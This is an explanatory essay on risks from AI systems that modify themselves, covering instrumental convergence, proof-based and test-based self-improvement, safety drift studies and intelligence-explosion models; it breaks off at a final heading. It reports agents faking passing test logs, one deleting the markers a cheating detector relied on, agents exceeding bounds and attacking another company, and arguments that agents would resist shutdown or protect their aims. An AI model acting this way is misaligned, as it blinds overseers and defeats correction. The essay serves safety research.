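# Risks from AI systems that can modify themselves, build their own hardware and control weapons

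## What is the worry, and what does a reader need to know first?

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The harm it can do depends on how capable it is and what it can reach, and three abilities increase both. A system that can modify itself or build its own successors may become more capable than the version people tested. A system that can design and make its own hardware depends less on the people who supply its chips and electricity today. A system that operates weapons can kill without first persuading or tricking a person into doing it.

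People disagree about how close any of this is. In an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain said that anyone with a firm timetable for self-improving AI struck him as "deluded or selling something", but that many leaders of the big AI companies believe they are close to it. Even short of a catastrophe, he saw plenty to worry about in how people are building general-purpose AI into supply chains, accounting, aircraft routing and the deployment of armed forces.

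### Aims, abilities and access

Arguments about AI risk often go wrong because people run together a system's aims, its abilities and its access.

An aim need not involve desire or feeling. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains the word with the chess program Deep Blue, which "aims for checkmate" only in the sense that it calculates where each move would lead and favours moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. Abilities are what a system can do when it has the chance, such as writing working code or planning a long task. Access covers the tools, accounts, machines and permissions that people have given the system, or that it has taken.

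Suppose a company trains a model to handle open cases, and the training happens to reward a short list of cases rather than resolved ones. A customer-service chatbot trained this way would be a nuisance, closing complaints without answering them until somebody noticed. If the same model commanded armed drones patrolling a border, where the open cases were unidentified vehicles, it could shorten its list either by identifying a vehicle or by destroying it. The model would have the same faulty aim and be no more capable than before, but it would now have access to weapons.

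(The line between ability and access is not perfectly clean, because a capable enough system can obtain access that nobody gave it. Zittrain's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Systems whose training was supposed to keep them within bounds exceeded those bounds, he said, "particularly when handed actually impossible problems to solve".)

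### Weights, scaffolds and agents

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with a very large number of connections between them. CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023) uses soccer-playing robots in a Google laboratory to show how such a network learns. The developers told the robots to score but did not program them to play soccer. Whenever a robot scored, a signal went back through the layers and strengthened the connections that had led to the goal. Mistakes weakened connections in the same way. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training is the process that sets the weights.

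No engineer writes down what a trained network will do. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who made neural networks practical, said in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), "It's not something that anybody programmed." Engineers therefore can't look up the system's aim in its code.

This is also how models acquire unintended aims. Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes essay, imagines a judge who trains a model by rating its answers. The judge wants the model to learn the rule "answer honestly and accurately", but it could instead learn "work out what this judge believes, and give the answer the judge will think correct". Both rules earn the same ratings when the judge is right, but the second earns better ratings when the judge is wrong. The training therefore favours the unintended rule, and the judge can't tell this from the ratings alone.

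A language model by itself turns text into more text. To make it act, developers surround it with a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that language models had "little or no agency", and he cited Auto-GPT, an early scaffold, as evidence that they could acquire it. Agents have since become ordinary products.

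Self-modification, the first of the three powers, means that an AI system changes its own scaffold, memory or weights. Agents that edit their own scaffolds already exist. An AI system can also design or train a new model, called a successor. If each successor is better at building models than its parent was, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Loss of control, in the usual sense, begins when people can no longer predict, correct or stop what an AI system does. The support chatbot in the example is misaligned, but the company still controls it because it can switch the chatbot off that afternoon.

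Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely define control before they discuss losing it. They define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals". So nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, or a fair lottery, which no one can reliably win.

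On this account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, including enough time to react. The cybernetics literature calls this requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Misalignment is a failure of the fourth requirement only. An officer supervising drones that pick targets faster than she can read the screen lacks the time to react that the third requires, even if the drones' aims are good.

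The definition is very broad. It counts an airline chatbot offering discounts against company policy as a loss of control, and even courts being swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where no AI has gained control. The narrower sense is more useful for the dangers of self-modification, hardware and weapons. But Chin and colleagues' point that control comes in degrees and at different levels applies to that sense too. For example, a general might lose control of one drone squadron and still command the army. They also cite Stix and colleagues, who in 2025 proposed judging a loss of control by its severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues traced part of the danger to a system's deployment context and permissions, that is, to its access.

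### Why almost any aim could lead to the same behaviour

Many researchers expect trouble from a powerful AI system with a faulty aim, although such an aim need not lead to anything dramatic. They base this on an argument about instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any aim.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. In a talk the next month, whose transcript he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that even a chess-playing robot, the most harmless machine he could think of, would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". If the robot is switched off, it wins no more games, so by its own standard it would be very bad to let that happen. More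 computers would help it play better, so it has reason to take them.

The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let $U(o)$ be the value that an agent's aim assigns to an outcome $o$, and $P(o \mid a)$ the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action $a$. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action with the highest

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

Adding options never lowers the score of the best one, so an agent with more money, machines or time does at least as well by its own measure. Switching the agent off removes options, which can't raise that score. If someone replaces its aim $U$ with a different aim $V$, the agent will from then on choose whatever scores best on $V$. Those choices can't score higher on $U$ than the ones it would otherwise have made, so an agent that still has $U$ has reason to prevent the change.

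An AI system that can modify itself has a strong incentive to install a better algorithm, because it would improve every later decision. But a modification that subtly changed the system's aims would, judged by its present aims, make every later decision worse. Omohundro concluded that such systems would study themselves closely before making changes. He also thought it hopeless to forbid the changes, because a system with reason to make them would treat a barrier as another problem to solve. For instance, it could build a second agent to run the computations it could not run itself.

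In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Without this second claim, one could hope that a clever enough machine would see that its aim was bad. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", observing that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though filing them is useful for nearly everything else they want. He also suspected that for software, which can copy itself and change bodies, keeping its final goals intact would matter more than keeping any particular copy running. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider readership. According to the philosophical draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, he and Omohundro both expect that an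 agent whose wishes we know nothing about will want to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources.

### Where the argument is weak

The symbols above describe an agent with one stable $U$ that reaches far into the future, and much of the conclusion depends on this assumption. A system that aims only to get its current answer right gains nothing from existing tomorrow. "At least as well" also includes exactly as well, and seizing a data centre takes resources and carries risks that may outweigh the gain.

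Omohundro gave a reason why AI systems would come to fit the assumption. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and an adversary can profit from those preferences. Markets and evolution reduce such inconsistencies only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A system that inspects and rewrites itself could look for all of them in advance, and would end up close to the rational agent of economic theory. Because the argument depends on self-modification, it is weakest for systems that cannot rewrite themselves and gets stronger as systems gain that ability.

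Today's models are networks shaped by training. They have no explicit utility function that anyone can point to, and whether they plan consistently over long periods is an open question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) therefore treats the thesis as a conditional claim that capability and goal-directedness may together make self-preservation or resource-seeking useful under some conditions. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of trial-and-error training in which a program can check the answers.) The paper also cautions that when a model behaves as the thesis predicts in a test, this does not show that it has a matching internal goal or would behave the same way elsewhere.

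The *Instrumental Convergence?* draft argues that if an agent's desires are picked at random, we should not give better than even odds that its choices will promote its survival, its own enhancement or its control of resources. This seriously weakens the loosest versions of the claim, but it does less to weaken the worry about actual systems, because developers don't pick aims at random. They train systems to succeed at long and difficult tasks, and resources and continued operation plainly help with those tasks.

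In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models tasks at a computer terminal and counted, over 1,680 samples, how often they broke instructions because doing so was more useful for some goal. Most of the models did it, but rarely. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9%. This concentration makes the behaviour look more like a product of particular training and situations than a rule that holds for all goal-seeking systems. However, the behaviour appeared even though the test gave the models little encouragement.

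### Where the worry came from

The fear of machines that improve themselves is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

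The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, but Good had already noticed some of the difficulties. Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

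Hinton brought the warnings to a mass audience in an October 2023 interview with CBS News. He said that AI systems might escape control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves", and he called for a world treaty to ban military robots. Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots* (2024) reports that in October 2013 he had already signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, went through the CBS transcript line by line and judged Hinton wrong about some of the science but "right about what's at stake".

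Hinton returned to both subjects in December 2024, when he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In his *Banquet speech* (Hinton, 2024), he warned of "horrendous lethal weapons that decide by themselves who to kill or maim", and said of machines more intelligent than people that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". He listed the weapons as a short-term risk and the loss of control as a long-term one. A few days earlier, he had told an interviewer that anyone certain all will be well is crazy, and so is anyone certain the machines will take over.

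## What happens to an AI system's safeguards when it modifies itself?

An AI agent has safeguards in several places. Training sets the weights so that the model refuses some requests. The scaffold contains written rules, such as "ask before sending money", and often code that blocks particular actions. Outside the agent, people read its logs, test it and can switch it off. How self-modification affects these safeguards depends on which parts of itself the agent can rewrite and who checks the changes.

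### What an agent can change, and who approves it

The easiest part of an agent to change is the text it reads before it acts, meaning its memory and standing instructions. After a task, the agent notes what went well or badly and copies any lesson that looks useful into a file it will read before later tasks. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a test assistant that works this way, modelled on agents such as the open-source OpenClaw. Its user can praise or complain but never edits the files, so in effect the agent approves its own changes.

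An agent can also edit its scaffold code, for example by writing itself a new tool. Live-SWE-agent, a system covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), does this while working on a task. Other research systems keep or discard the new version based on a test. People write the test beforehand and can read the changes afterwards, but they don't approve each edit.

The weights are the hardest part of an AI system for it to reach. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet has no access to them. Researchers who have a model's weights can let it write its own exercises and train on those, though they still choose the method, start the run and decide whether to use the result. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that mixing in safety training along the way is harder when the model writes the exercises than when developers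 pick the data themselves.

### Changes that come with a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical AI system that would modify itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher and a list of axioms, which are statements assumed to be true. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its environment, and the utility it should maximise, for example total future reward minus a penalty for computation. The searcher goes through pairs of possible rewrites and proofs, looking for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

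"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to search, and perhaps finding something better later. A rewrite that passes has therefore already beaten the option of waiting, and this is why Schmidhuber could show that the accepted change is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. (The best by its own utility, of course. A badly chosen utility would enjoy the same protection as a good one.)

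Nobody has built a useful self-improving AI this way. Schmidhuber set out one limit, which comes from Kurt Gödel's work on logic. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove will help, however good it is. In practice, such a proof also requires axioms that capture how the system will behave in the world, and nobody has these for a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a tool for running tests. Although the tool seems bound to help, whether it does depends on the model's training, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another, so developers have to try it to find out.

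Even a system with perfect axioms would have trouble when the thing it builds will go on proving things for itself. Suppose a parent system takes an action only if it can prove, in some proof system $T$, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. The parent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, since the successor will meet situations that the parent hasn't foreseen. It has to rely on a general principle: if the successor proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe. With $S(b)$ for "action $b$ is safe" and $\Box$ for "$T$ can prove that", the parent needs a proof, for every $b$, of

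$$\Box S(b) \rightarrow S(b).$$

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. For any statement $P$, if $T$ can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ (if $P$ is provable in $T$, then $P$ is true), then $T$ can prove $P$ itself. A parent that proved this principle for every action could therefore also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. So a consistent proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, and the same limit applies to the proofs of a successor that uses the same system.

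Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) encountered this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* while looking for agents that "tile", meaning that each one approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but then every generation can prove less than the one before.

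In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities. They also sketch results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Language-model agents don't act on formal proofs. Löb's theorem rules out one attractive way of guaranteeing that they will keep their safeguards, but it gives no reason to expect that they will lose them.

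### Changes that come with a test score

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with an experiment. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a growing collection of coding agents that modify their own scaffolds. The language model inside them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays frozen. The collection starts with one simple agent that can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats a loop:

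1. It picks a parent from the archive, which holds every working agent so far.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of one of the parent's failed attempts at a task and describes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
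5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent follows a formula. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solved and $n_i$ is the number of its working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

Among agents with no children, one that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has four working children, it is only about twice as likely. So the search favours good agents but still uses poor ones, and two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

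The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. The agents learned to view files by line and to replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, scores improved early and then levelled off, which suggests the improved agents were better than the original at improving agents.

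The o1 model in step 2 could see the benchmark's private tests, so answers might have leaked into the agents and inflated the score. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. Much of the gain evidently carries over to other tests and models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on a separate benchmark, Polyglot, where the original agent had scored 14.2%. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the old model, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original one.

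In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with time limits and didn't let them edit the archive or the selection rule. They found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmark leaves out properties such as safety. A coding benchmark doesn't test for safeguards, so a child agent that loses one doesn't score any lower.

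In a side experiment, when its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a test run as plain text, with passing results, without running anything. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which worked on the project, the invented log then became part of the agent's context, and the agent carried on as though its code had passed.

The researchers set the machine to stop the model from faking tool calls. They had the scaffold write special markers into the record whenever a real tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. The experiment ran for 150 rounds, with three tasks for each agent. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, after earlier agents in its line had tried measures such as filtering out invented tool results. Another reached a perfect 2 after only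 two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. They caught this case because the archive records every change.

The agent may not have been trying to disable its monitor. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a human programmer might also make to tidy the code. The edit raised the score either way. When a loop selects edits by score, a safeguard can fail without a scheming agent, because one of many edits may happen to break the measurement.

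### Judging agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent which codes better is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak link. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation between the score the Darwin Gödel Machine uses and the best result among an agent's descendants was 0.285, where 1 is perfect.

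Their system therefore scores an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants and taking the share passed. This score had a correlation of 0.778 with later success. The system also decides separately when to test an existing agent and when to create a new one, so it needn't waste tests on an agent that keeps failing. From the same 40% start, it solved 34 of the 60 tasks (56.7%), against 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin version, which is a small difference. The saving in computation was larger, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231.

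Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of each agent's prospects could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. But the proof assumes that only the final agent's score on the tasks matters, so it offers no assurance about properties the tasks don't test. Their main experiments measured coding ability and left the weights fixed.

Later systems let the agent change more of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin design so that an agent can rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) surveys, a reviewer agent evolves along with the coding agent it reviews. The benchmark is then most of what people still hold fixed, so its contents matter a great deal.

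### What happens to safety along the way

Shao and colleagues tested the safety of agents produced by existing self-improvement methods. They covered changes to an agent's memory, weights, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers). They called the unintended harmful results "misevolution".

Notes that an AI system writes for itself can weaken the safeguards it learned in training, even when its weights don't change. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder model spent three rounds fixing bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those notes. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

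In a second, more artificial memory experiment, researchers wrote 40 short histories in which some action had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a request for which that action was wrong. One medical assistant, whose record favoured reassurance, comforted a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Several leading models chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the histories. The experiment shows how easily a misleading history can steer an agent, but not how often one would arise. In one simulation, such a history developed without researchers writing it. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to link refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

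When models changed their own weights, safety declined more gradually. The researchers tested models that had trained on exercises they generated themselves, mostly coding and planning problems, and all of them became less safe, even where the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and started clicking on phishing sites. (Some of the starting models were "base" models, which have had little training in refusal and so had less to lose.)

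For the workflow route, an automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for the best way to arrange model calls on coding problems. It settled on making three independent attempts and then combining them into one answer. With this workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which is the more dangerous one when the request is for malware.

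The tool experiments did not compare agents before and after they modified themselves, so they measure unsafe behavior more than the loss of safeguards. Across eight models, agents that wrote a tool for a harmless task and then reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues offered agents public software projects with malicious code hidden inside, the best model refused only 7.28% of them. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it to check for safety raised the refusal rate to 69.0%.

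Other simple remedies helped less. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. A round of safety training after self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

### Tracing a failure to a change

A fall in an average doesn't show that self-modification caused any particular failure, because language-model agents vary from run to run and some would have failed without modifying themselves. Das and colleagues make this criticism of the misevolution study and designed SEABench to address it.

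The benchmark has an AI personal assistant manage 89 files of a fictional person's data, including emails, a calendar, finances and health records. Each of its 48 sequences begins with ordinary tasks during which the agent may modify itself. The researchers let it change only one part at a time: its instruction files, how it handles memory, or its tools. Then they switch self-modification off and give it new tasks in which a habit it may have picked up would be harmful. For example, an agent that learned to gather every relevant record for a medical appointment might later do the same for a request from an employer. The agent can complete every test safely.

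A failure counts only if it passes two checks that link it to the agent's changes to itself. First, an identical agent that never modified itself must behave safely on the same test. Second, another language model rates on a five-point scale how far the failure stems from something the agent wrote earlier, and the rating must be at least 4. With three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna), the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, while the unmodified agents failed none. The self-modifying agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%.

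The unmodified twins have a perfect record because the researchers selected for it, using an automatic search that rewrote the tasks to find cases where the self-modifying agent fails and its twin doesn't. A fairer comparison covers every version of a task that the search tried, with 3,435 attempts for each kind of agent. The self-modifying agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unmodified ones 833 times (24.3%). Only the self-modifying agent failed on 514 versions, and only the unmodified one failed on 242. Self-modification increased failures overall, but by much less than the selected cases suggest, and even this wider set of tasks came from a search for failures. Das and colleagues also note that their method attributes failures to the process of self-modification as a whole. To attribute them to a particular note or tool, they would need a twin that differed in that item alone.

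Changing tools was the most dangerous, with failures in 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when the caller asked it to, instead of by default. Instruction files tended to fail because rules with words like "always" or "all future" overrode the safety instructions at the top of the file.

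How well monitoring works also depends on where a failure comes from. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures that came from instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that came from tools. When the fault is in a tool, the reasoning can look sensible until the agent uses that tool.

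### Drift and lock-in

These failures are all examples of drift, in which safeguards erode although neither people nor the AI system is trying to remove them. There is good evidence for drift from several models and several methods of self-improvement, but the rates were measured in test environments and may not hold for products in use. Drift is fairly easy to undo if somebody notices it. If the weights are frozen, deleting the notes and restoring the old scaffold brings back the original agent, and if the weights have changed, people can reload an earlier copy.

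Another danger is lock-in, in which a capable system has a bad aim and protects it from correction. This concern rests on the argument that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to protect its current aim. Self-modification would give such an agent more ways to do so. It could write the aim into its memory, tools and weights, so that correcting one would leave the aim intact in the others. It could also alter the records people use to check on it, or train a successor to share the aim.

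None of the experiments above tested lock-in, since none gave a system a goal and then tried to remove it. The deletion of the markers comes closest, because it shows that a self-modifying agent can damage a tool people use to observe it. But the deletion only improved a score, and people still controlled the weights, the benchmark and the archive.

Drift seems to be evidence that present agents are unlikely to lock in their aims. To protect an aim through repeated rewriting, a system has to know which parts of itself carry the aim and leave them intact while changing the rest. An agent that loses much of its ability to refuse by taking notes on bug fixes doesn't seem good at keeping anything constant. Later agents may be better at it, because a system with a stable aim would have reason to notice drift and learn to prevent it, as Omohundro argued. Progress on the theory of trust between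 agents wouldn't remove the risk of lock-in, since a method that let a well-meaning agent keep its aims through any number of rewrites would presumably work just as well for one with bad aims.

Drift might also give a system an aim that nobody chose, and the system might later become capable enough to defend that aim. So far, though, the experiments have measured behaviour rather than aims. They looked at refusals, disclosures of private information and insecure code.

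## How fast could AI systems improve themselves, and would they choose to?

An AI system can defend a bad aim only if it is capable enough, so the danger depends partly on how quickly AI systems could improve their own abilities. The self-modifying agents described so far mostly rewrote their notes, tools and scaffolds. In a more powerful kind of self-improvement, AI systems would take over the research that produces each new model, and so build their own successors.

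### The software loop

AI improves partly because developers use more computing power (compute) and partly because they find better software, meaning training methods, network designs, data and scaffolds. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, with a lot of uncertainty. The estimate is based on how much compute it takes to train or run a language model of a given standard.

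They then asked what would happen if AI systems did all of this research while the stock of chips stayed the same. (In reality the stock would keep growing, and AI might help design and make the chips too.) Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

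Their simplest example has one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second needs six papers, which take the two researchers three months, and the third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second takes 1.5 months, the third takes a little over 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Doublings speed up if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slow down if each needs more.

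The general version has a single parameter $r$, the returns to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all research effort so far. Let $A$ be software efficiency and $E$ the total effort to date. In suitable units,

$$A = E^{\,r}.$$

When AI systems do the research on fixed hardware, the effort they add each month is proportional to $A$. Differentiating gives $dA/dt = rE^{\,r-1}\,dE/dt$, and since $E^{\,r-1} = A^{1-1/r}$, the growth rate of efficiency is

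$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\,1-1/r}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the previous one, which is about 0.89 times as long for $r=1.2$ and 1.19 times as long for $r=0.8$. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes three months:

| $r$ | Length of second doubling | Total gain after one year | Total gain after two years |
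|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 months | about 10-fold | about 40-fold |
| 1.0 | 3.0 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | about 31-fold | about 240,000-fold |

After a year, the steady and accelerating cases differ by only a factor of two, and people who measure software progress would struggle to tell which one they were in. After two years, the difference is enormous. With $r=1.2$, the doubling time halves every six doublings, so infinitely many doublings take a total of $3/(1-0.891)$, or about 27.5 months, at which point efficiency in theory becomes infinite.

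### What breaks the series

Efficiency can't become infinite, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. As software nears that limit, $r$ must fall towards zero. The limit may be far off. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, guess that software alone could increase the effective compute of fixed hardware by about 13 orders of magnitude, or about 43 doublings, which they compare to four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 the whole way, the limit would cut only the last few days off the 27-month series. In practice $r$ would start falling earlier, and nobody knows how much earlier.

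Training time is a more immediate obstacle. Davidson and colleagues say training a leading model takes about three months, and in the $r=1.2$ series every doubling after the first takes less than that. After 18 doublings, the next one takes 11 days. Eth and Davidson see two ways around this. Some improvements, such as better scaffolds, prompts and short rounds of fine-tuning, need no new training run. Developers can also use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, for example, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They conclude that training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it. This seems right if the gains that don't need long training runs keep coming, which they say is an open question.

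Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Eth and Davidson also work out the case of $r=0.7$ with a first doubling of one month, which might be the pace when AI systems first take over all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. They call this a fizzle, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

### Estimates of r, and the dispute over compute

Researchers can already estimate $r$ by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, did this for image recognition and got 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Epoch used the number of researchers as a stand-in for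 effort. The image recognition figure also reflects only reductions in the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the loop also depends on the computing power needed to run it.

Eth and Davidson adjusted upwards for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities, which efficiency figures miss, and reached a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for the fixed supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues report a figure of 1.2, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate. These estimates are not fully independent, because the forum version of Davidson and Houlden's paper says that it and Eth and Davidson both "draw heavily on estimates from Besiroglu et al. (2024)".

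The biggest disagreement is about compute. All the historical data come from a period when researchers had more compute each year and used much of it for experiments. If they needed the extra compute to turn their ideas into progress, adding a million AI researchers to a fixed number of chips might achieve little.

Suppose monthly research effort is $L^{1/3}K^{2/3}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is compute. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then raises effort by only 26%, and the returns to extra labour are a third of the returns to research as a whole. The loop would accelerate only if $r$ for all inputs together were above 3. An automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives compute about this weight and concludes that the effective returns are below 1.

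That formula assumes that compute stays equally important no matter how many researchers there are. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get more out of each chip. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and a larger workforce could catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Eth and Davidson also give a reason to expect returns to diminish faster than in the past. Each past increase in compute may have opened up a new set of easy improvements that only work at the larger scale, and fixed hardware would end those increases.

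In 2025, the economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. AI companies could settle much of this question by randomly assigning teams different amounts of compute and comparing their progress. For now, estimates of how fast AI systems could improve themselves depend more on what people assume about compute than on anything anyone has measured.

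### How strong the loop is in late 2026

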